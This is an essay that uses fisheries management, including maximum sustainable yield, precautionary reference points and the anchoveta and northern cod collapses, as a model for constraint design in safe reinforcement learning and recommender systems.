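# Precautionary reference points from fisheries management as a model for constraints in safe reinforcement learning

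## The problem that fisheries and learning agents share

Fisheries management is the practice of deciding how much fish people may take from a wild population. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The two fields developed separately, but in both, gains made now can deplete the source of later gains. A fishing fleet earns money from the fish it catches, and next year's catch has to grow from the fish it leaves behind. Similarly, a recommender system that receives a reward each time someone watches a video may be reducing that person's willingness to watch more.

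After fish stocks repeatedly collapsed, fisheries managers adopted precautionary reference points, which are stock sizes and fishing rates, fixed in advance, at which they change how they manage the fishery. Safe reinforcement learning constrains what an agent may do in pursuit of reward, and it has its own tools for a related purpose. How much it can borrow from fisheries management depends on how similar the two fields' problems are.

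### One equation for cod, attention and trust

A stock is the amount of a renewable resource present at a given time. From one period to the next it changes like this:

next stock = stock + growth − take

For cod, the stock is the tonnes of fish in the water, growth is what spawning and weight gain add once natural deaths are subtracted, and the take is the catch. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, uses the standard textbook form of the growth term, the logistic curve:

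$$x_{t+1} = x_t + r x_t\left(1 - \frac{x_t}{K}\right) - h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $h_t$ is the catch, $r$ is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock, and $K$ is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock settles. With the lecture's values of $r = 0.5$ and $K = 1{,}000$ tonnes, a stock of 100 tonnes adds 45 tonnes in a year, a stock of 500 adds 125, and a stock of 900 adds 45. Growth is limited by too few spawners when the stock is small and by crowding when it is large. Fisheries scientists call the yearly addition surplus production, because a fleet can catch that much without shrinking the stock. Its peak, 125 tonnes here, is the maximum sustainable yield, which managers around the world adopted as their goal after the Second World War.

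Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, wrote down nearly the same equation for the user of a recommender system. Their stock is "interest", a number between 0 and 1 that use runs down and rest restores. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with later ones, it reads:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + g z_t(1 - z_t) - d \lambda_t z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the user's interest, $\lambda_t$ is the rate at which they visit, $g$ sets how fast interest recovers, and $d$ sets how much each visit drains it. This is the cod equation with a carrying capacity of 1 and a catch proportional to fishing effort. The two are alike because Saig and Rosenfeld borrowed their model from population ecology, and they describe recommendation as "sustainable resource management". They tested it on simulated users built from real ratings of films and books, and they leave open how well such a simplified model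 fits real people.

The same equation can describe trust in an institution, though with less support. Suppose a charity has an agent write its fundraising appeals. The stock is donors' readiness to believe the charity. It grows when the charity keeps its promises and its accounts prove accurate, and each alarming or misleading appeal reduces it. This is an analogy, not a fitted model, and a logistic curve for the growth of trust would be a guess.

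The cases differ in whether the reward measures what is removed. In a fishery, the reward and the take are the same tonnes of fish, so a manager with honest landing records knows how much has left the stock. A video platform earns visits but depletes viewers' interest, and its logs don't record the conversion rate $d$ between the two. A charity counts donations but knows even less about how much each appeal reduces donors' willingness to give.

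No one sees the stock directly, either. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) simulates walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta's lakes and gives the manager a biomass estimate with a random error of about 10 per cent. Even an exact figure would be incomplete, because many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones but call for a different decision. Attention poses a further problem because, in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, visits keep rising while interest falls and drop only some time after interest has run down. A platform that tracks only visits would therefore mistake the approach to a slump for success.

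In the logistic model, a stock grows back from any size above zero once fishing stops, and some real stocks do recover. Pacific Coast lingcod had fallen by 1993 to about 27 per cent of the biomass that supports maximum sustainable yield, and managers declared it rebuilt in 2005. Other stocks show depensation, a fall in growth per individual when numbers get low, which can keep a stock small even after fishing stops. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) simulates a fishery with depensation in a reservoir that can hold 40 units of fish. Once the stock fell below 13 units, it had almost no chance of recovering, even with no further fishing.

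### The same problem in the language of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a description of a problem in which each decision changes the situation for the next. At every step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action, often with some chance involved. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a fishery this way, with the number of fish as the state, the quota as the action, and the harvest the fleet actually brings in as the reward. The reward contains no term for the fish left in the water, so they count only through the harvests they make possible later.

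An agent that sees only a noisy survey of the stock faces a partially observed Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve than a fully observed one. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) treats setting fish quotas as this kind of problem.

The discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ and tries to maximise the expected sum. A loss 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ but 12 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$. In the cod example, a tonne left in the sea becomes at most 1.5 tonnes a year later. If $\gamma$ is below two-thirds, those 1.5 tonnes are worth less to the agent than one tonne today, and the best policy is to take every fish at once. An agent that knew the equation perfectly would do the same, so more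 data or better training would not prevent this.

In this literature, a "safe" agent is one that meets the constraint its designers wrote down, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. If the constraint doesn't cover the fish stock, an agent can meet it and still wipe out the stock. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews the large branch of the field in which an agent maximises reward subject to an explicit constraint, and identifies seven common ways to write that constraint. Some put a ceiling on the expected total of a cost. Others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the agent to respect a threshold at every step with certainty. In a fishery with a floor of 200 tonnes, the loosest would let the stock dip below the floor occasionally, as long as the expected total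 cost of the dips stayed under the ceiling. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, also treats the cost and probability versions as related but not equivalent.

Three terms from the two fields will recur:

- A reference point is a stock level or fishing rate against which managers judge a fishery, either as a limit they try not to cross or as a target they aim for.
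- A harvest control rule is, in the words of Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* (2016), a set of "pre-agreed guidelines" that turn indicators of the stock's condition into a permitted amount of fishing.
- A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with a safety constraint added, most often a budget that the expected total of some cost must not exceed.

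### Why an agent can miss a penalty that comes late

When the cod stock is at 500 tonnes, a fleet can catch 125 tonnes a year and the stock will replace them. If a fleet catches 150 tonnes a year instead, the equation shows it bringing in the full 150 tonnes for eleven years in a row. Over that time the stock falls from 500 tonnes to 475 after one year, 365 after five, 245 after eight and 14 after eleven. In the twelfth year there are about 21 tonnes left to catch, and none after that.

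For eleven years the reward shows no sign of trouble, and the depleting fleet catches 20 per cent more each year than the sustainable one. The sustainable fleet's total catch does not overtake it until year 14. An agent trained on ten-year episodes would score 1,500 tonnes for depletion against 1,250 for restraint, and would learn to deplete. With no end date, the better-scoring policy depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$ depletion still scores higher, with a discounted total of 687 tonnes against 625, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ restraint scores higher, with 1,250 against 1,036.

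Even with a long enough horizon and mild enough discounting, the agent still has to work out which of its actions did the damage. This is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) traces much of its difficulty to feedback that is late, noisy and contains little information about causes. Feedback on overfishing has all of these features. In the example, the sea emptied because each catch took somewhat more than the stock could replace. The first year's decline was 5 per cent, half the survey error that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues assumed for walleye, so an agent that observed the stock as well as the catch could easily mistake the change for noise.

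An agent can still learn this lesson. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent that did not know the growth equation, and it came close to the best possible quota policy. But it trained in a simulator, where each new attempt begins with a healthy stock, even after a collapse. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent with a simulator, which can sample the result of any action in any state, from an agent that learns online, which gets data only from the actions it takes. An online agent may have to collapse a stock to find out where it collapses. Conventional algorithms also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. That assumption fails where the agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action, as Wachi and colleagues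 point out, and so it fails for a fish stock below its point of recovery.

### Where the comparison stands

Researchers have already applied reinforcement learning to fisheries. Besides the two quota studies above, *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compares learned policies with the standard kinds of harvest rule in models with up to three interacting species. All of this work proposes learning algorithms as a solution to fishery problems.

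The reverse would be a method that builds the limits, targets and buffers of fisheries management into the constraints of a learning agent. Three searches of the arXiv preprint server and one of the wider web found no such method. So few searches could have missed work that uses other words for the same idea, but nothing suggests an established line of research.

A few studies come close to connecting fisheries limits with safe reinforcement learning. In their reservoir study, Schmid and colleagues seek the largest catch over 100 steps that keeps at least a 75 per cent chance of the stock never dropping below 13 units. They set this floor where recovery fails, which is also the reasoning behind many limit reference points. However, they compute the policy from a known model, so no agent has to learn. *Volterra Sweeping Processes with Multivalued Perturbations under Compactness Conditions*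 (2026), a work of pure control mathematics, uses a biomass limit as the edge of a "safe set" that the system may not leave. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) treats a harvest control rule as a recovery plan and examines which stock sizes would reach a target zone within five steps with a probability above 90 per cent. Each of these studies uses the fishery as a worked example for a general technique. Saig and Rosenfeld apply ecology to a system that learns from its users, but they aim to maximise long-run engagement and set no level below which interest must not fall.

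The comparison is an argument that draws on two literatures, and the fisheries record alone cannot show that a borrowed rule would work on a recommender system or a fundraising agent. For each such case, we would need to establish whether there is a stock, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it regrows.

A resource is a stock only if taking more today leaves less for tomorrow. Suppose a viewer stops watching tonight because the videos are dull, but comes back tomorrow just as keen however long the session lasted. This viewer's attention is not a stock that viewing depletes. A cap on viewing would therefore conserve nothing, though it might be a good idea for other reasons.

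A harvest control rule needs an estimate of the stock. Fisheries agencies can send out their own survey vessels, so their estimate need not depend on what the fleet reports. A platform tends to estimate a user's interest from clicks and visits, the same numbers its agent is trained to increase.

A fishery differs from a mine because fish stocks can regrow. If the growth term is zero, any steady harvest eventually exhausts the stock, so the only choice is how fast to deplete it. If the stock regrows when it is large but not when it is small, sustaining a yield depends on knowing roughly where that change happens and keeping the stock well above it.

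## How maximising yield led to collapse

Several large fisheries collapsed under the goal of maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which seems cautious because a fleet that takes exactly the MSY should be able to take the same catch again next year. The causes were partly the mathematics of the maximum and partly how people used the number. The distinction matters when designing constraints for a learning agent, because a bad rule needs a different fix from a good rule that nobody follows.

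### The maximum, and two ways to aim at it

With $B$ for the stock's biomass, the logistic growth term from the cod example is

$$G(B) = rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K}\right)$$

The slope of this curve is $r(1 - 2B/K)$, which reaches zero at $B = K/2$, so the stock produces the most new fish at half its carrying capacity. Putting $K/2$ into the formula gives the peak, $rK/4$, which is the MSY. Dividing this catch by the stock, $K/2$, gives the harvest rate, $r/2$.

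A stock with $K = 100$ thousand tonnes and $r = 0.4$ has an MSY of 10 thousand tonnes a year, taken from a stock of 50 thousand tonnes at a harvest rate of 0.2. Growth and fishing are continuous here, unlike the yearly steps in the earlier cod example. A manager can aim for this maximum with a fixed quota of 10 thousand tonnes a year or a fixed harvest rate of 0.2. If the manager knows $r$ and $K$ exactly and nothing disturbs the stock, the two give the same result.

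Now suppose the manager overestimates the MSY by 10 per cent and sets the quota at 11. Writing $u = B - 50$ for the distance from the peak, the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -1 - 0.004u^2$$

The 1 is the amount by which the quota exceeds the MSY, and the other term is the growth lost as the stock moves away from the peak. Both terms reduce the stock, so it has no equilibrium. It falls from 50 to about 45 in five years, to 38 in ten and to 28 in fifteen, and it reaches zero after about 20. The 10 per cent fall over the first five years is small enough for survey error to hide. By the time the decline is unmistakable, the stock's natural growth has slowed and the quota is a larger share of what remains.

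A harvest rate 10 per cent too high, 0.22, also takes 11 at first. But the catch shrinks with the stock, and the decline stops when the stock reaches 45, where growth and catch are both 9.9 a year. In general, a rate that is wrong by a fraction $\varepsilon$ settles at a stock of $\frac{K}{2}(1 - \varepsilon)$ and a catch of $(1 - \varepsilon^2)$ times the MSY. Because the error is squared, a 10 per cent mistake reduces the yield by 1 per cent.

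| Error in the manager's figure | Fixed quota, starting from a stock of 50 | Fixed harvest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | Quota 9: stock rises to 66 | Rate 0.18: stock 55, catch 9.9 |
| 10% too high | Quota 11: stock gone in 20 years | Rate 0.22: stock 45, catch 9.9 |
| 50% too high | Quota 15: stock gone in 7 years | Rate 0.30: stock 25, catch 7.5 |
| 100% too high | Quota 20: stock gone in 4 years | Rate 0.40: stock dwindles to nothing |

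In reinforcement learning terms, a fixed quota is a policy that ignores the state. A fixed harvest rate responds to the state, and this feedback limits the damage from small errors, but someone has to estimate the stock every year. If they overestimate it by 10 per cent, an intended rate of 0.2 becomes a true rate of 0.22, which does little harm. If they keep estimating it at twice its true size, the true rate is 0.4 and the stock disappears.

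Even a quota set at exactly the MSY can still cause collapse when growth varies from year to year. The quota equals average growth at the stock size where growth is highest, but exceeds it at any smaller size, so one bad year can start a decline that average years do not reverse. QuantEcon simulated 2,000 fisheries for 100 years under each of two policies, with random shocks that typically changed a year's growth by about 15 per cent. Under a constant quota at the MSY, 68.5 per cent of the fisheries collapsed. None collapsed under constant fishing effort, which takes a constant share of the stock.

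A lasting change in the sea can have the same effect as a miscalculation. If colder water or scarcer food lowers $r$ from 0.4 to 0.3, the MSY drops to 7.5, and a quota of 10 that was correct last year is now a third too high. The fixed harvest rate of 0.2 would instead lower the stock to 33 and the catch to 6.7, and both would then remain stable.

### Stocks that stop growing back

The logistic curve is forgiving at the bottom, because growth per fish is highest when fish are few. Depensation, also called the Allee effect, reverses this. Scattered fish may struggle to find mates, for example, or a fixed number of predators may eat a larger share of them. Diekert (2013), in *Optimal management of renewable resources*, separates ordinary depensation from critical depensation, where growth turns negative below some minimum viable stock. A simple curve with this property is

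$$G(B) = rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K}\right)\left(\frac{B}{A} - 1\right)$$

where $A$ is the minimum viable stock. With $r = 0.4$, $K = 100$ and $A = 20$, an unfished stock of 25 grows by 1.9 a year, while an unfished stock of 15 shrinks by 1.3 a year. A poor survey could easily confuse the two.

Critical depensation removes some of the protection a harvest rate gives. In the logistic model, a manager who finds the rate too high can lower it later and the stock will recover. If there is a threshold at 20 and the stock has already fallen to 15, no new rate will bring it back. The harm done by setting the rate too high therefore depends on how close the stock was to the threshold at the time.

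### When the best plan is to use the stock up

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that collapse doesn't require ignorance, because an owner with full control of a fishery could rationally destroy it. Economists had blamed overfishing on competition between boats. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes Clark's argument that a single corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

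The reasoning treats fish as an investment. An owner can leave a tonne in the sea, where it adds to next year's growth, or catch it, sell it and put the money in the bank. If the price is steady and fishing costs do not depend on the stock, the owner fishes down to the point where the last tonne left in the sea earns the same as the bank. With a discount rate of $\delta$, that point is where $G'(B) = \delta$, which for the logistic curve gives

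$$B^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

In the example, an owner who does not discount the future keeps the stock at 50. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year the best stock is 37.5, and at 20 per cent it is 25, with a yearly catch of 7.5. At 40 per cent, which equals $r$, the best stock is zero. This rate corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.67, close to the two-thirds found earlier for cod.

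Sinn (1982) points out that Clark's result requires more than a high discount rate. The most important further condition is that the last fish must still sell for more than it costs to catch. In 2007 the economists Quentin Grafton and Tom Kompas and the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn challenged the argument on this point. They studied two Pacific tuna stocks, Australia's northern tiger prawn and its orange roughy, and found that profits would turn negative long before the fish ran out. With more fish in the water, boats needed 20 to 30 per cent less effort for about the same catch, so the most profitable stock was larger than the MSY stock.

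Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that fears of extinction under private ownership were "regrettably, not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton, in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment*, answered that nobody could presume extinction, and that the most profitable stock size might exceed the MSY stock size even when the fish grew slowly and the owner discounted future profits heavily.

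The risk of collapse depends heavily on whether fish get harder to catch as they become scarce. Tuna spread across an ocean do, but fish that gather in dense schools may not. In Diekert's extreme case of perfect schooling, the catch from a day's fishing does not depend on the size of the stock, so there is no rising cost per fish to protect the last ones. A recommender system would probably lack this protection too, since showing one more video costs a platform about the same whether the viewer is keen or tired.

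Depensation makes the owner's incentives worse. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that if a stock has a minimum viable size and starts close enough above it, extinction is the most profitable plan at any positive discount rate below the species' growth potential. The stock grows so slowly near this threshold that the wait for a worthwhile harvest can be arbitrarily long, while the existing fish can be sold now. The result requires only that some fish below the threshold are worth catching, and it holds even if the cost of catching the last ones is infinite. Without a minimum viable size, a high discount rate makes extinction optimal only for small starting stocks, and a large stock may be safe. Extinction can therefore be the most profitable plan for a stock that somebody else has depleted, even for an optimiser that would have conserved a healthy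 one.

### Warnings that arrive late and fleets that cannot shrink

Overfishing tends to increase catches at first. Suppose the fleet in the example raises its harvest rate from 0.2 to 0.3 when the stock is 50. The catch jumps from 10 to 15 and stays above the MSY for almost seven years, while the boats work through fish that had accumulated earlier, before falling towards its long-run level of 7.5. *Two Mechanisms That Make it Impossible to Maintain Peak-Period Yields*, a study of Pacific salmon and other fishes, reports that yields in real fisheries are likewise larger while the exploitation rate is rising than while it is steady, and that there is "no easily detectable symptom" when a fishery passes its optimum.

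Catch rates can hide the decline as well. The standard model assumes that a day's fishing brings in a constant fraction of the stock, so halving the stock halves the daily catch. But if the fish draw together as their numbers fall, and skippers know where to look, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock does. If it varies with the square root of the stock, for example, the daily catch has only halved when three-quarters of the fish have gone. A manager who assumes the catch rate is proportional to the stock would then think that half the fish remain, twice the true number.

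By the time the evidence is clear, the fleet may be too large to cut. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, call this a ratchet, because nothing restrains investment in good years and there is strong pressure not to undo it in bad ones. In stable times, harvests settle near the level that steady-state theory predicts, which is often already too high. A run of good years then brings investment in boats and processing plants. When conditions return to normal, jobs and loans depend on catches that the stock can no longer support, so the industry asks the government for help. The subsidies are supposed to be temporary, but they keep the extra boats at sea.

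Ludwig and colleagues also doubt that better science would settle the matter in time. Nobody can run a controlled, repeated experiment on an ocean, and a test that lowers catches costs the industry money now with no guaranteed return. Natural swings in fish numbers hide the early effects of overfishing. State scientists warned that the California sardine catch could not grow without limit and recommended an annual quota. The industry found other scientists who said it was virtually impossible to overfish such a species. People were still arguing about the cause of the stock's collapse decades later.

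Their claim that people "inevitably" overexploit resources is too strong. They themselves describe Pacific salmon as a contrast: after managers let more fish spawn and reduced interception at sea, Alaska had record catches, helped by favourable ocean conditions. The Pacific lingcod recovery is another exception. The ratchet is better evidence of what creates pressure to overexploit than of overexploitation being inevitable.

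### Peru's anchoveta

The anchoveta is a small fish that lives in the cold, nutrient-rich waters off Peru. Peruvian factories turned it into meal and oil. Fishing on a significant scale began in 1957, and by 1964 the catch had reached 8 million tonnes and Peru was landing more fish than any other country. *Stock Assessment of the Peruvian Anchovy (Engraulis ringens)* lists fish meal and copper as the country's two biggest earners of foreign exchange, so cutting the catch would have hurt the economy.

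Peru had scientific advice from a UN-supported marine research institute, and detailed catch statistics from an early stage. The institute found heavy exploitation by 1965 and estimated the sustainable yield at around 8 to 10 million tonnes "under average conditions", or more when fewer seabirds competed for the fish. In 1970 and 1971 the fleet's catch exceeded that range, and the yearly catch peaked at more than 12 million tonnes.

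Conditions departed from the average in 1972, when a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, disrupted the cold currents on which the anchoveta depend. The catch fell to near zero within a few years, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Ludwig and colleagues call it the most spectacular collapse in the history of fishing. They also report that two decades later scientists still disagreed about how much of the collapse was due to El Niño and how much to fishing.

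In *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery*, W. G. Clark of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization notes that the earlier assessments had found no large changes in the population before 1972, but that the data were poor enough to have hidden such changes. The paper credits the assessments with preventing an excessive increase in fishing effort, and suggests they might have been adequate if ocean conditions had been steadier. But it faults them for making no allowance for the population behaving very differently from before. Eight to 10 million tonnes may have been a fair estimate of the average yield and still a dangerous amount to catch in 1972.

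The fishery later recovered. According to *The Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery* (Orlic, 2010), it again consistently yields 6 to 10 million tonnes and remains the world's largest single-species fishery.

### Northern cod

The cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, declined through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s. Myers and Cadigan (1994) report in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?* that the biomass of spawning fish fell from an estimated 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 tonnes in 1992, a loss of almost 99 per cent. Between 1991 and 1992, the official estimate of harvestable cod dropped by 500,000 tonnes. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, expecting the closure to last two years, but the moratorium lasted until 2024.

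Such a sudden drop suggested that something had killed the fish over the unusually cold winter of 1991. Myers and Cadigan tested this idea and found a problem in how the assessment used its surveys. Research vessels estimate the number of cod at each age, and the standard method treats the errors in those estimates as independent. But when a survey overcounted three-year-olds, it usually overcounted four-year-olds too, perhaps because of the weather or the way the crew handled the net. The correlation was about 0.85. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten age groups with errors this correlated provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

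Once they allowed for this, they no longer found evidence of a sudden die-off in early 1991, and their estimate of the number of cod aged three to twelve in 1992 fell from 332 million to 204 million. Much of the apparent crash was a decline that had begun years earlier but that the assessment was late to show. In their reconstruction, the stock fell from 1,171 million fish in 1985 to 683 million in 1988 and 318 million in 1991.

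Fishing had meanwhile become much heavier. Fisheries scientists measure its intensity as fishing mortality, a continuous rate. A rate of 1 would leave 37 per cent of the fish alive after a year if nothing else killed them. For eight-year-old cod, the estimated rate rose from 0.37 in 1980 to 0.60 in 1986 and 1.36 in 1990. Canada's stated target was about 0.2, which it had chosen as more cautious than fishing for the maximum yield.

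Overestimates can lead to overfishing in two ways. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats, and an optimistic estimate in any one year produces a quota that is too high. A popular account of northern cod blames commercial catch rates, which stayed high while the fish bunched together. Myers and Cadigan confirmed the bunching by applying the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to the distribution of cod across 76 survey areas. They found that the cod were becoming more concentrated well before 1991. Boats could therefore have caught a larger share of the stock without spending more time at sea.

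Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the historical stock from research surveys alone and compared the result with estimates that also used commercial catch rates. The catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that a wrong assumption about how catch rate relates to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This weakens the simplest explanation, that one bad indicator misled everyone. It does not rule out the other sources of error, including the correlated survey errors, which would have inflated even an assessment that used no commercial data.

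The case for cold water and natural deaths as causes of the cod collapse has grown stronger since 1994. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At the peak rate, only 8 per cent would survive a year, even without fishing. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991, and the agency links the wider collapse of the ecosystem to extreme cold and overfishing.

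Myers and Cadigan had themselves found a significant rise in natural mortality when they added the 1993 data, but they distrusted this result because the model fitted those data badly. They also pointed out that similarly cold and icy conditions were common between 1800 and 1950, when the stock supported catches of 200,000 tonnes a year.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe successive events. The Canadian agency estimates that fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Fishing mortality for older cod was already above 1 in 1989 and 1990, before natural deaths peaked. The most likely explanation is that heavy fishing had already removed most of the stock when cold and hunger struck the rest. The exact shares of deaths from fishing and natural causes remain uncertain, partly because unreported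 catches can look like natural deaths in the data.

### Did anyone follow the maximum?

The vast majority of regional fisheries bodies have adopted MSY, according to Tsikliras and Froese (2019), but the famous collapses were seldom clean tests of it. California's sardine fleet had no annual quota of the kind scientists had requested. Peru's fleet took more than the estimated sustainable yield just before the crash, and Canada fished cod at several times its own target rate. These are well-known disasters and not a random sample, so they can't show how often managers exceeded the advice they received. However, *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models* reports that managers or politicians who were given a range of estimates frequently set quotas from the riskier end.

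Peter Larkin, a Canadian fisheries biologist, criticised the concept of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) in 1977. According to Ludwig and colleagues' summary, he argued that fisheries scientists could not control how, where or how much people fished, and that this led to the loss of some substocks of herring, cod, ocean perch, salmon and lake trout. Larkin concluded that no fishery could keep taking an MSY calculated from its own past catches.

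Substocks can be lost even when everybody obeys the rule. Suppose the example stock consists of two populations, each with a carrying capacity of 50, one growing at $r = 0.6$ and the other at $r = 0.2$. As long as both are equally depleted, together they behave like a single stock with $K = 100$ and $r = 0.4$, so a manager who cannot tell them apart sets the harvest rate at 0.2. That equals the slower population's maximum growth rate, so the slower population declines towards zero. The faster one settles at 33 and yields 6.7 a year, a third less than the expected 10. A constraint based on the average user of a recommender system could fail in the same way, protecting people whose interest recovers quickly but letting the system exhaust the interest of those who recover slowly.

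Some scientists responded by recommending different targets to managers. Gulland and Boerema, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, judged the simple sustainable yield an inadequate guide for complex stocks and set out several alternatives, including a catch calculated from a desired harvesting rate. That would address the fixed quota's weakness, but not the problem of a fleet that ignores the rate or a survey estimate that is double the true stock. Software can enforce a limit on an agent more reliably than a ministry can enforce one on a fleet, but the operator still has to choose the limit, often from uncertain estimates and with revenue at stake, much as fisheries ministers did.

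## Limits, targets and the buffer between them

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement changed maximum sustainable yield from a target to a limit. The treaty covers fish that migrate over long distances or straddle the line between national waters and the high seas. Annex II contains guidelines for how states should set and use precautionary reference points (United Nations, 1995). The text grew out of a working group that the negotiating conference set up in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a newsletter on UN talks.

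### What the agreement changed

The annex distinguishes limits, which keep fishing within "safe biological limits", from targets, which express what managers want from the fishery. Managers had been aiming for the fishing rate that gives MSY. Under the annex, that rate "should be regarded as a minimum standard for limit reference points", so managers may set the limit below it but not above it.

Paragraph 5 of the annex requires the risk of exceeding a limit to be "very low", without giving a number, but requires only that targets not be exceeded "on average". ICCAT (2000), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, later explained that a fishery should exceed its target about half the time but avoid its limit with high probability, and that the right probability depends on how bad the consequences of exceeding the limit would be.

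The two tests require a gap between target and limit. The example stock from the last section has a carrying capacity of 100 thousand tonnes, a growth rate of 0.4 and an MSY harvest rate of 0.2. If the true rate typically misses the intended one by about 25 per cent, because boats overrun their quotas and surveys are inaccurate, a manager who aims at 0.2 will exceed it in half of all years. To exceed it in only one year in twenty, the manager has to aim at about 0.13. The stock then settles at 67 thousand tonnes instead of 50, and the yearly catch at 8.9 thousand tonnes instead of 10.

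Reducing fishing pressure by a third therefore reduces the catch by 11 per cent. The loss may be smaller for real stocks. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, simulated four European stocks and found that fishing at around 60 per cent of the MSY rate lost less than 5 per cent of the long-term yield, compared with 16 per cent in the logistic example.

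In safe reinforcement learning, a ceiling on expected cost resembles the test for a target, because good outcomes can offset bad ones. A chance constraint, which keeps the probability of a bad event below a stated value, resembles the test for a limit.

The agreement sets limits for stock size as well as the fishing rate. Where a stock is still healthy, managers must keep fishing at or below the MSY rate and keep the biomass above a preset threshold. Fisheries scientists distinguish overfishing, which is fishing too hard, from an overfished stock, which has become too small. A fleet can overfish a large stock for years before the stock counts as overfished, and a depleted stock stays overfished for years after fishing slows. For a learning agent, a limit on the fishing rate would restrict its actions, and a limit on biomass would restrict the states it may bring about.

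The agreement also requires states to be "more cautious when information is uncertain" and forbids them from using a lack of scientific information as a reason to postpone action. California's sardine industry had benefited from the opposite presumption, that the catch could grow as long as scientists disagreed. Finally, reference points must trigger action that managers have agreed in advance, and some of it must start while the stock is still approaching the limit.

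### A target in one treaty and a limit in another

ICCAT's founding convention of 1966 lets the commission recommend measures that keep tuna at levels "which will permit the maximum sustainable catch". The commission's scientists took this to mean that the MSY rate is the target, and at their 1999 meeting in Dublin they described the new agreement as "potentially in conflict" with the convention. The conflict is substantive because a fishery exceeds its target half the time and should almost never exceed its limit, so one number can serve as both only if nobody ever makes an error.

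The Dublin group had a reason not to give up the old target at once, since it knew of no stock that had collapsed while fishing stayed near the MSY rate for a substantial period. But it also knew of very few fisheries that had stayed near that rate for long, so the absence of collapses is weak evidence. Of the 15 Atlantic stocks it classified, ten were being fished above the MSY rate, and eight of those were also smaller than the biomass that supports MSY. The group accepted that a fishery held at what seemed to be the MSY rate could be well above it, and decided to test the question by simulation.

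Other bodies read the annex differently. Scientists at NAFO, which manages fisheries in the Northwest Atlantic, took it literally and set their fishing limit at the MSY rate. The European Union objected that international agreements did not support this as a general rule. The reply, according to NAFO's record, was that managers there had already used targets as low as two-thirds of the MSY rate, and that this had not protected the area's groundfish.

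ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, advises governments on Northeast Atlantic stocks. In the late 1990s it started from a much higher limit, close to the fishing rate that would eventually wipe out a stock, and subtracted a safety margin. In the example stock, the extinction rate is 0.4. The wider of ICES's usual margins would lower this to 0.24, still above the MSY rate of 0.2. A manager could follow that advice, run little risk of fishing the stock to extinction, and still break paragraph 7 of the annex. ICES has since capped its recommended rate so that the long-term chance of a stock falling below its biomass limit is no more than 5 per cent.

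The legal conflict at ICCAT is long-standing. In 2010 a group of its scientists agreed that the commission should use both limits and targets, but noted that the UN agreement bound only 26 of the commission's 48 parties (ICCAT, 2011). One proposal before the group was to keep MSY as a target as long as managers also stated how likely they were to reach it.

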